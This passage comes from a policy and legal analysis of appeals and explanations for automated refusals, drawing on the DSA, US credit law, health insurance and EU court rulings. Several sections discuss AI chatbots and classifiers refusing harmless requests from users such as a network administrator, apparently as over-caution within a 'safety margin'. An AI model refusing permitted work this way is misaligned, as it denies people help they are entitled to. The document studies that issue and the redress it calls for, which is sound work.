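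Vermeulen and Lemoine (*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026) note that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but that its chat function does not necessarily search the web. They consider the chat function's status unsettled. A Commission source told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*) that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot that, like Grok, is built into a social network.

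Article 17 applies to hosting services, so being a search engine does not by itself bring ChatGPT under it. The DSA defines a search engine only as an "intermediary service", a broader category that also includes services that only transmit information. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that search engines are hosting services, but they acknowledge that scholars disagree.

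Lorente and Gardhouse also argue that ChatGPT is itself a hosting service, because it stores users' prompts and their custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and files. Philipp Hacker and colleagues took the opposite view in 2023, arguing that the model, not the user, produces the text. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that the model produces the answers but say that the prompts still come from the user. Their argument is stronger for custom GPTs, which people deliberately save and share, than for prompts, which people type to get an answer.

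Even if a chatbot is a hosting service, Article 17 applies to a refusal only if the refusal counts as one of the restrictions it lists. The rule on removing or hiding content does not fit well, because it covers information "provided by the recipient of the service". The administrator did not provide the missing answer, and she can still see her question.

She would do better to argue that the company suspended part of its service because her prompt broke its terms. Anthropic's sample refusal gives her some support, since it says the "request" could enable cyber harm. But suspending a service normally means cutting off access for a time, and she can ask another question immediately.

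She would also have to show that the company refused because it considered her prompt illegal or contrary to its terms. If her question was one of the probably harmless ones in Anthropic's safety margin, the company could say that she broke no rule and that Article 17 therefore does not apply. Users refused over harmless questions have the best reason to complain, but they would then have a weaker claim to a statement of reasons than users who broke the rules.

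A refusal therefore probably falls outside Article 17, although the text leaves room for the opposite argument. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) takes a similar view of the DSA as a whole, arguing that its idea of content moderation does not easily extend to chatbots because the law is geared towards content from users. Article 17 fits other decisions by AI companies better. The table gives the most likely reading for users in the EU.

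| Decision | Statement needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot refuses a question | Probably not | The user did not provide the missing answer, and the service continues |
| A weaker model answers instead | Probably not | The user still receives an answer |
| OpenAI removes a user's public custom GPT for breaking its terms | Probably yes | The user wrote it and asked OpenAI to store it |
| A company suspends an account because of harmful prompts | Yes, if the chatbot is a hosting service | Article 17 lists account suspensions, and the user provided the prompts |
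| A company suspends an account opened in an unsupported country | Probably not | The ground is the user's location, not any content |
| A social network removes an AI-generated image that a user posted | Yes | The user provided the image, whatever software made it |

If Article 17 did apply to refusals, Anthropic would have to add the facts, the exact term, the role of automation and the means of redress to its sample message, which gives only the restriction and a broad category. Anthropic could add the last three with a template. To supply the facts, it would have to identify what in the prompt led to the refusal.

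## Appeals: who uses them, what they change and how they can be designed

The social network that removed the network administrator's warning about her mail server must also give her a way to challenge the decision. Article 20 of the DSA gives her at least six months to complain to the social network, free of charge. Article 21 lets her take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. People who report a post can use both routes if the social network leaves it up, so appeals can correct some wrong approvals as well as wrong removals.

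Both articles apply to online platforms, so ChatGPT's designation as a search engine does not by itself give users either route when ChatGPT refuses to answer a question.

### Complaints to the platform

The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) notes that Article 20 bars platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves in the first two years, and that platforms reversed 30% of them.

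In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up figures from the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The table shows some of the results.

| Service | Complaints | Reversed in full or in part |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| Shein | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
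| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |
| All services that gave outcomes | 45.3 million | 39.1% |

Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints, more than any service in the table, but did not report how many it upheld.

The DSA also lets platforms stop processing complaints from people who often send manifestly unfounded ones. YouTube did this 1.5 million times in the half-year, or more than once for every five complaints it received. Its low reversal rate may mean that it gets many unfounded complaints or that it rejects valid ones.

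A complaint is most useful when it adds something the first decision lacked. The administrator's best point is that her code only checks for the flaw. If the appeal form has no space to explain this, the reviewer has only the information the classifier had and may well make the same mistake. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge decisions effectively, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). The Commission objected that users had trouble explaining why they disagreed or supplying evidence. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that Meta, which owns both platforms, denies breaking the law and says it has changed its appeals tools.

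### Disputes before an outside body

Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, count eleven certified out-of-court dispute bodies. These bodies' decisions do not bind platforms, which only have to engage with them in good faith. Few users take disputes to the bodies. Maynard found 14,989 disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The bodies ruled on 7,770 disputes and found against the platform in 85.5%.

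Platforms lose many disputes by default, so that percentage is less damning than it looks. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the larger bodies, asks the platform for the disputed content and, if nothing arrives within 30 days, may decide in the user's favour without having seen it. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, found 12,400 eligible and decided 10,285. The table's figures for suspension disputes received and found eligible are estimates based on the Centre's totals.

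| What the user disputed | Decisions | Decided by default | Overturned when the Centre saw the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of an account | About 5,200 | About 97% | 35% |
| Removal of content | Nearly 1,800 | About two-thirds | 52% |
| A refusal to remove reported content | More than 3,200 | About a third | 63% |
| All disputes | 10,285 | 72% | 59% |

If defaults count, the Centre found against platforms 88% of the time. The 85.5% in the platforms' own reports probably includes many defaults too.

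Meta supplied Appeals Centre Europe with the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. The Centre says that platforms sometimes claim they cannot find the post, or send only the text of the user's profile. Platforms can have legitimate reasons for not sharing content. In 2025 YouTube said the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. YouTube and the Centre have since agreed on terms, and YouTube has begun to send content.

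A default often gives the user nothing beyond a favourable decision. Nobody outside the platform has examined the post, so the platform has no new reason to reverse its own decision. The Centre also takes 65 days on average. This is within the DSA's usual limit of 90, but the administrator's warning about a new software flaw would be of little use two months later.

Whether a user benefits from winning depends heavily on the platform. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights in Berlin, compare five dispute settlement bodies, including User Rights. It received 8,749 cases and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible. It found against the platform in 84.4% of the cases it concluded, and in 72.1% of those in which it examined the substance. TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in almost 90% of cases, while Meta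 did so in about 13%. Users got what they had asked for in 69% of cases against TikTok, 53% against LinkedIn and less than 7% against Meta.

User Rights also starts by sending the user's explanation to the platform, which can correct its decision before anyone rules on the case. This step ended 35.8% of completed cases, but the share ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. Many of these users may only have needed someone at the platform to read their explanation.

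### Who brings disputes

In 44% of the Centre's eligible disputes, users wanted an account back. In 39%, people or organisations wanted a platform to remove somebody else's content, and in 16%, people wanted their own content restored. France and Belgium sent the most disputes, ahead of the much more populous Germany. Germans may be no less dissatisfied, since they can also take disputes to User Rights in Berlin.

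Campaign groups can report and dispute some content that individual victims cannot. The Slovak association digiQ, for example, reported hate speech in Slovak that platforms' automated filters had missed or never assessed. The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 84% of the digiQ disputes in which it saw the content. digiQ chose which posts to dispute, so this figure is not the platforms' error rate for all reported Slovak posts.

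These groups have had little practical success. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from digiQ and two similar groups, and it knows of only a handful that they have carried out. *Rights without reach* (2025) describes a separate test by HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. HateAid reported 301 posts that it considered criminal, then filed 134 internal complaints and 50 out-of-court disputes. Platforms removed only about half of the posts. HateAid chose and assessed the posts itself, so platforms may have been right to leave some of them up.

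### What a free appeal does to the caseload

The law's drafters expected users to risk some money on a dispute. Sullivan and colleagues trace the out-of-court system to a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which participants played a game imitating content moderation. Outside review made the platform's decisions more accurate. But in the experiment the reviewer's rulings were binding, and the complainant paid a significant fee, which the platform refunded only if the complaint succeeded. The platform paid the reviewer only when the platform lost.

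The final law made the user's fee optional and nominal. Since users choose the body, one that charges loses business to free ones, and all eleven are now free to users. The platform pays whether it wins or loses. Sullivan and colleagues, who help to run a working group of platforms, argue that this rewards bodies for the number of cases they take. Platforms have an interest in fewer disputes, and Google, Meta and TikTok have warned of inconsistency and abuse, according to MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity*.

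A fee would discourage some people with weak cases, but also people with good cases and little money. The figures don't show which effect is larger. User Rights rejected almost half the cases it received, but about half of those rejections concerned disputes outside the scope of Article 21, which suggests confusion about the rules more than abuse. A refundable fee also makes little sense when most decisions are defaults, because the user would get it back without anyone having judged the complaint's merits.

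The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which outside researchers completed in November 2026, lists five problem areas: fees, eligibility, the exchange of case information, telling users that dispute settlement bodies exist, and carrying out decisions. On December 4 the Commission opened a call for evidence on the DSA that covers both appeal routes. It aims to finish its evaluation by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*.

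### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

An overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that a reviewer reverses, while an error rate for refusals is the share of all refusals that were wrong. The two can differ because most people who are refused something never appeal, and those who do may have unusually strong cases, more time or an easier form to fill in. Maynard calls the platforms' 39.1% overturn rate the closest thing the DSA provides to a self-graded error rate, but it covers only decisions that were appealed.

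Suppose three gates each refuse 10,000 requests, and a perfect reviewer decides every appeal.

| | Gate A | Gate B | Gate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Appeals against correct refusals | 100 | 100 | 900 |
| Overturn rate | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Error rate | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| Wrong refusals that remain | 400 | 1,900 | 400 |

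Gates A and B have the same overturn rate, but B makes four times as many mistakes. Perhaps B's appeal form is hard to find in its notices, so most people give up. Gate C is as accurate as A, but it offers one-click appeals, which many people file with little hope of success. A company could therefore lower its overturn rate without helping its users, by attracting more appeals that fail.

Real reviewers also distort the overturn rate. It will be low if they usually defer to the first decision, even when the gate is bad, and a good platform will still have a high rate if the appeals body often decides by default.

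If the reversals are right, the number of successful appeals is a minimum for the number of errors. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions in the second half of 2025, or 46% of those that users complained about. If all the reversed decisions were among the 258.7 million actions that TikTok reported taking on its own initiative, it reversed just under 3% of those actions. The true error rate could be much higher, because nobody reviewed the decisions that users did not complain about.

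### The same pattern in US health insurance

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. For some treatments they require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve the treatment before it will cover it. Insurers increasingly use AI to review these requests, but the national figures do not separate decisions that involved AI from the rest.

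*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers reversed 80.7% of those at least in part. So for every 10,000 denials, insurers reversed about 928, and 8,850 were never appealed. If every denial had been appealed, insurers might have reversed anywhere from 9% to 98% of them, and these figures alone can't narrow that range.

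A refusal can be reversed on appeal because the doctor supplies a document that was missing from the original request. The insurer judged the original file correctly, but the patient still had to wait for treatment that should have been approved. A gate that has no information that the administrator runs the server makes a similar error.

Differences between insurers do not clearly support the idea that only the strongest cases are appealed when few people appeal. Kaiser's members appealed the smallest share of denials in 2024, 1.6%, but it also had the lowest overturn rate, 51.0%. Centene had the highest, 95.5%. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, so its disputes may differ from those at other insurers.

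KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in 2025. This is not necessarily a fall from the earlier 80.7%, because the new figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers, and KFF weighted it by the number of members. Insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so the share of all denials they reversed is unknown.

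The same analysis found lower overturn rates in two other markets: 47% in privately managed plans under Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. One possible reason is that, of the three markets, only Medicare Advantage automatically sends a case to an independent reviewer when an insurer upholds its own denial. Insurers may examine appeals more closely when they know an outsider will check the result, according to the US health department's inspector general.

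The three markets also cover different patients and treatments, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it points to a weakness in the European design, where a user who loses a complaint has to find an outside body and start again. Automatic referral would send many more rejected complaints to outside review. With tens of millions of complaints every half-year, this would probably be practical in Europe only for serious decisions such as account suspensions.

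### How reasons and appeals affect users

Even an appeal that changes nothing might help if it taught people the rules or made the system seem fairer. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert tested whether explanations have the first effect in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), using 32 million posts from Reddit, a discussion site where volunteers moderate most communities. Users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from software worked about as well as those from human moderators, which is encouraging for platforms that handle too many removals to explain each one by hand.

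In this observational study, moderators chose which removals to explain, and they may have taken more trouble with users who seemed willing to learn. The statistical models could adjust only for recorded differences. A later study, *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2024), compared matched groups of users in two large Reddit communities and found that people who saw explanations given to others went on to post more. This supports the idea that explanations affect behaviour, but the study measured participation and did not retest whether users who receive explanations break fewer rules.

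Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, ran an online experiment that compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. No form of appeal made participants see the moderation decision as fairer or more trustworthy, see the platform as more accountable, or feel more in control. When they wrote appeals, many participants objected to the use of automation, the system's inconsistency or the aim of moderating content. A reviewer who can only restore or remove one post cannot address these objections.

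Adding an appeal form may therefore not improve a company's reputation. But the experiment measured opinions, and an appeal can correct an error even if the person thinks no better of the platform.

### Individual rights or review of the whole system

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that people should have a legal right to contest important decisions made by AI. They observe that American proposals for regulating AI relied mostly on checking systems in advance, and they want to add an individual right. They base this right on due process, the legal principle that an institution must hear people before or soon after it takes something important from them. On this view, letting people contest decisions corrects errors and also treats them as entitled to an answer.

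They distinguish forms of contestation by whether the law lays down detailed steps or sets a general standard, and by whether it guarantees only a procedure or also a right to a particular outcome. The DSA mostly guarantees a procedure. Article 20 entitles the administrator to a review of the removal but gives her no independent right to have the post on the network.

Evelyn Douek, in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), thinks lawmakers have put too much faith in such reviews. She argues that moderation is more like running a large bureaucracy than deciding a series of small court cases, which is how lawmakers imagine it. The most important decisions come earlier, when a company chooses what its classifiers detect, how many mistakes of each kind to accept and which languages to staff. Each appeal covers only one result of those choices, and only if somebody complains. Douek would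 put more effort into publishing plans, auditing, studying errors in groups, and separating the staff who enforce the rules from those with commercial or political interests.

Much of the evidence supports Douek on this point. For instance, even a successful appeal by the administrator would not change Anthropic's safety margin for Fable 5. Similarly, after the Appeals Centre's decisions on hate speech, platforms have failed to remove most of the posts, let alone change the filters that missed them.

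Kaminski and Urban's position is a good reply. An audit measures average performance, but a platform that is right 99% of the time still owes something to the person in the other 1%. That person may also have a fact that shows the decision was wrong, which an auditor who reads only the platform's file will not find. Individual cases can also reveal wider faults. Tech Policy Press' *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up* makes this argument for the Appeals Centre, whose disputes helped show that platforms were missing hate speech in Slovak.

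Douek's argument also applies to the pattern in Slovak, which came to light because digiQ had the time and knowledge to file disputes. A language community without such a group could have the same problem and send no complaints, so a platform that used appeals to decide what to fix would improve moderation for the best-organised users first. Checking a random sample of posts in each language would not depend on anyone complaining.

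The two positions are compatible in principle, and the DSA requires some of both. Besides publishing accuracy figures, the largest platforms must undergo an independent audit every year, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The disagreement is mainly about where to spend limited time and money. The case for an individual hearing is strongest when a decision takes away someone's account or livelihood. For a single refused prompt, which the user can often reword, finding the fault in the gate will usually help more people.

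### Six ways to find mistakes

The options below differ in what they cost and in which mistakes they can find.

| Design | Main cost | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons on request | Storing each case until someone asks | False positives that the user suspects | Wrong approvals, and refusals that people accept |
| Fuller reasons for graver decisions | Staff time on a small number of cases | Mistaken bans and refusals of access | Small errors that affect many people |
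| A second model | Computing and a short delay | Slips that the first model made by chance | Blind spots that both models share |
| Human review | Minutes of staff time for each case | Mistakes about context or new evidence | Cases that nobody sends to a person |
| An outside body | Fees, weeks of delay and sharing data | The company's misreading of its own rules | Cases without the content, and bad rules |
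| Random audit | Staff time on cases that nobody disputes | Unnoticed errors of both kinds | Most individual errors, and rare ones |

Giving reasons only on request takes little work because few people ask. If gate A's users asked about 2% of its 10,000 refusals, the company would have to produce 200 rationales instead of 10,000. But users can ask only if they know that a gate acted, so the company still has to send everyone affected a short notice. A company can also give fuller reasons for more serious decisions, such as bans, but it has to decide in advance which decisions are serious. That can depend on context the gate lacks. For example, refusing a question about a mail server looks trivial unless the gate has information that the server is under threat that night.

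A second model could recheck every refusal within seconds. Suppose it repeats 20% of gate A's 500 mistakes and wrongly releases 2% of the 9,500 correct refusals. It would release 400 harmless requests, but also 190 harmful ones. If it had similar training and the same instructions as the first model, it might repeat 80% of the mistakes, releasing only 100 harmless requests and no fewer harmful ones. Using it only on the 200 appeals would limit the harmful releases to about two, but would leave in place the 400 wrong refusals that nobody appealed.

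Human review takes a lot of staff at a platform's scale. TikTok's 15.4 million complaints in half a year come to about 84,000 a day. At two minutes each, they would occupy about 350 people for eight hours every day. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. Reviewing all 104 million at the same speed would take about 2,400 people. Waiting for complaints is therefore a reasonable way to ration reviewers' time, provided that the reviewer reads what the user wrote and can overrule the software.

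Only a random audit can distinguish gate A from gate B. Each gate leaves 9,800 unappealed refusals, of which 400 are wrong at A and 1,900 at B. An auditor who checked 400 of these refusals at random would expect to find about 16 mistakes at A and 78 at B, a difference far too large to be due to chance. At five minutes a case, each audit would take about 33 hours. The company would learn how accurate its gate was and could start looking for the cause of the mistakes, but at gate A the audit would correct only about 16 of the 400 that remained.

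## Credit refusals and the legal right to an explanation

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. They have long experience of producing short, standard reasons for large numbers of automated decisions, and of arguing over whether those reasons are true. European law has fewer fixed forms but, since two recent court judgments, requires fuller explanations.

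### The American adverse action notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B implements it. A lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, these notices make lending decisions more transparent and help protect applicants against discrimination because lenders must specify their reasons.

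The lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it can give its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. This duty also applies to informal refusals. If a lender tells a customer that it would not approve a mortgage because of a bankruptcy in her record, it has denied an application.

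A lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that a lender may not simply cite its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score. Claude Code's message "Blocked by classifier" would not satisfy this rule, because it reports only that a classifier blocked the action.

Regulation B requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for refusing credit. It sets no fixed number, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says in its official interpretation that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. One of the regulation's sample forms has a checklist of about two dozen reasons, such as "length of employment" and "limited credit experience", and a space for any other. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can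 write "length of residence" without adding that she had moved too recently.

If the lender used a credit report, a second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), also applies. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute errors in it. The notice must generally also give the credit score the lender used, the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered the score (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). The applicant can therefore have errors in the report corrected, but neither law entitles her to have the lender reconsider its decision.

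### From one score to its stated reasons

Suppose a woman applies for a car loan. The lender adds up points for five factors and requires 100 to pass, and she gets 90. The numbers in this example are invented. To find the principal reasons for the refusal, the lender has to compare her points with those of other applicants. The official interpretation describes two acceptable comparisons, one with the average for all applicants and one with the average for applicants who scored at or just above 100.

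| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Her shortfall | Average, those who just passed | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past payments | 30 | 34 | 4 | 27 | None (3 above) |
| Share of card limits in use | 14 | 28 | 14 | 16 | 2 |
| Length of credit history | 12 | 19 | 7 | 20 | 8 |
| Income | 20 | 22 | 2 | 24 | 4 |
| Length of employment | 14 | 15 | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Total | 90 | 118 | 28 | 102 | 12 |

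Compared with all applicants, her four largest shortfalls are in card use, credit history, past payments and income. Compared with those who barely passed, they are in credit history, income, card use and employment. Past payments are not on the second list because she has a better payment record than most of that group.

Both lists are accurate, but they would lead her to do different things. If the notice lists card use first, she may pay off some of her balances, and could get the ten points she needs to pass if that raised her card-use points from 14 to 24. If it lists the length of her credit history first, she may conclude that she can only wait. The lender does not have to print the shortfalls, so she can't tell that one reason matters seven times as much as another.

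The points in this example are just added together, but in a more complex model the effect of one factor can depend on another. Suppose a second lender's model starts at 122 points, takes off 20 for a low income, and takes off 24 only if an applicant has both a short credit history and high card use. An applicant with all three problems gets 78, and the pass mark is again 100.

| Factor | Score if only this factor improved | Shapley value |
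|---|---|---|
| Low income | 98 | 20 |
| Short credit history | 102 | 12 |
| High card use | 102 | 12 |

The middle column comes from changing one factor at a time. The last column uses Shapley values, a common way of dividing a model's result among its inputs. This method adds the factors in every order and averages the points lost when each one is added. Income always lowers the score by 20 points. A short history lowers it by 24 if high card use has already been added and by nothing otherwise, so it averages 12, and the same goes for high card use.

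Shapley values rank income as the main reason for the refusal, yet a higher income alone would still leave this applicant two points short of approval. Changing one factor at a time ranks credit history and card use first, and improving either would get him the loan. A lender could defend either ranking as a description of its model, but the second is more useful to someone deciding what to do next.

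### The 2022 and 2023 circulars

Some lenders use models so complex that they struggle to identify their reasons for refusing credit. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB confirmed that these lenders must still give specific reasons, and that failing to understand their own model does not excuse them.

A year later, the CFPB warned in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) that a lender breaks the law if it picks the closest item on the checklist and that item does not reflect the actual reason, JD Supra reports. In the car loan example, the checklist has no item for the share of a card limit in use. The nearest is "excessive obligations in relation to income", which is a different problem. The lender should write the real reason in the space for other reasons.

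The 2023 circular also called for more detail than lenders usually gave. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of their purchases, "purchasing history" would probably not be enough of an explanation. This is hard to reconcile with the older interpretation that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. A short label is clear enough for a familiar factor like employment, but people learn little from one when the factor is unfamiliar.

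The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on May 12, 2025, together with 66 other guidance documents. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency reasoned that nobody can rely on guidance that goes beyond the law, and that it should reissue lawful guidance only where this would reduce the compliance burden. The status of the 2023 circular is less clear. The CFPB has replaced its text on the agency's website with a notice that the content "has been archived", without a date or a reason. But the National Consumer Law Center's online library marks the 2022 circular as withdrawn and has no such note on the 2023 one.

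Neither change repealed the duty to give reasons, which comes from ECOA and Regulation B. The circulars were policy statements addressed to the authorities that enforce the law. The sample notices were still in the regulation in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. A lender with an opaque model therefore still has to give specific reasons. But applicants have lost a clear federal statement that complexity is no excuse, and an applicant who sues would have to argue this from the regulation.

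### SCHUFA: when a score counts as the decision

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all kinds of personal data, not only credit data. Article 22 generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person usually has the right to have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

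SCHUFA is a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA for an explanation. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it had made no decision about OQ, because it only supplied scores and its customers decided whom to lend to.

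The Court of Justice of the European Union held in December 2023, in case C-634/21, that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low.

The Court wanted to close a gap that SCHUFA's argument would have left. SCHUFA understood the score but would have owed no explanation because it had not decided anything, while the bank that made the decision could not have explained a score it had not calculated. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the company that has the information. If a bank's staff really weigh the score against other evidence and often depart from it, though, the score probably does not count as the decision, so the ruling would not apply.

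The Court's reasoning could also apply to an AI company that buys in automated checks. If the company refused every applicant who got a low score from its outside identity checker, the checker may have made the decision. OpenAI refused the developer even though Persona had verified them, so Persona's result was clearly not decisive, and OpenAI would have to give the explanation.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must convey

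The second case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract at €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court found that the agency had not given CK meaningful information about the logic involved. She then had trouble getting that ruling enforced, and a court in Vienna referred the case to the Court of Justice. The Vienna court noted that the information the agency had given CK suggested her credit was good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

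The Court ruled in February 2025 that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The agency could not meet this duty by giving her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because she could not understand the decision from either. The Court suggested that the agency might tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

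Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed this kind of explanation in 2017. In the car loan example, it might read, "You would have passed if you had been using 30% of your card limits instead of 80%." The applicant could not learn this from either of the two American lists. But the lender would still have to choose which of many possible changes to mention, so a European explanation also depends on the method used to produce it.

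The agency had also claimed trade secrecy, and an Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger a business secret. The Court held that a country may not settle the matter with such a general rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

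This procedure could also suit AI companies that worry that explanations could help attackers. A company might show an authority why a classifier flagged someone and let the authority decide what to tell that person. However, the procedure is slow. The Court's judgment came more than five years after the first Austrian court ruled in CK's favour.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of the "high-risk" systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for assessing people's credit, screening job applicants and marking exams. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

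Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person refused credit on the basis of an AI system's output can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies when a human makes the final decision. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A bank would have to explain a loan refusal to the applicant, but the developer of its model would not.

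When the right begins is less clear. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed many of the Act's rules. According to the National Law Review, the main requirements for Annex III systems, which include systems for credit assessment, now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. The logging duties now start on the same date.

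The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 86 or postpone it by name. The amended timetable, reprinted in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, keeps August 2, 2026, as the general starting date and defers only three sections on high-risk systems. Article 86 is not in any of them, so on a literal reading it already applies. But one of the deferred sections contains the rule that makes a system high-risk, so a bank could argue that no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk yet. Another contains the developer's duty to give deployers the information they would need for an explanation.

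Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market when the deferred rules start only if their design later changes significantly. Every credit model now in use predates those rules. On this reading, Article 86 gives loan applicants no right to an explanation before December 2027, and a bank that keeps an old model unchanged might never owe them one under that article. Public authorities that use older systems have until August 2030 to make them comply. The GDPR has no such exception for old models, so for now it offers applicants more than Article 86 does.

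### Proposed changes to data protection law

A separate part of the Digital Omnibus, not yet law, would amend the GDPR. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) says the European Commission's proposal would change Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. A company could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. A bank could then refuse loans automatically without having to show that human review was impractical.

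National governments, which the Council of the EU represents, seem to have resisted the changes to the structure of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early Council compromise text appeared to drop them. The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's detailed summary, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists many amendments to the GDPR but none to Article 22, which suggests that the Council still wants to leave the article unchanged.

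The Council wants to make it easier to turn down excessive requests for personal data, a type of request people also use to ask about the logic of a decision. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) gives the example of someone who sends many near-identical requests solely to harm a company. A single request about a credit refusal should not count as excessive. In late October the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own position, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, and the two institutions must agree before anything changes.

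### Which duties could reach a refusal by an AI service

The table shows how these laws would apply to an individual who uses an AI service for her work, assuming that either the American or the European laws cover her, depending on where she lives.

| Law | Refused question | Suspended account | Refused access for security work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA | No | No | No |
| FCRA | No | Only if the company used a consumer report | Only if the company used a consumer report |
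| GDPR, automated decisions | Probably not | Probably, if no human really reviewed it | Possibly, if no human really reviewed it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | No | No |

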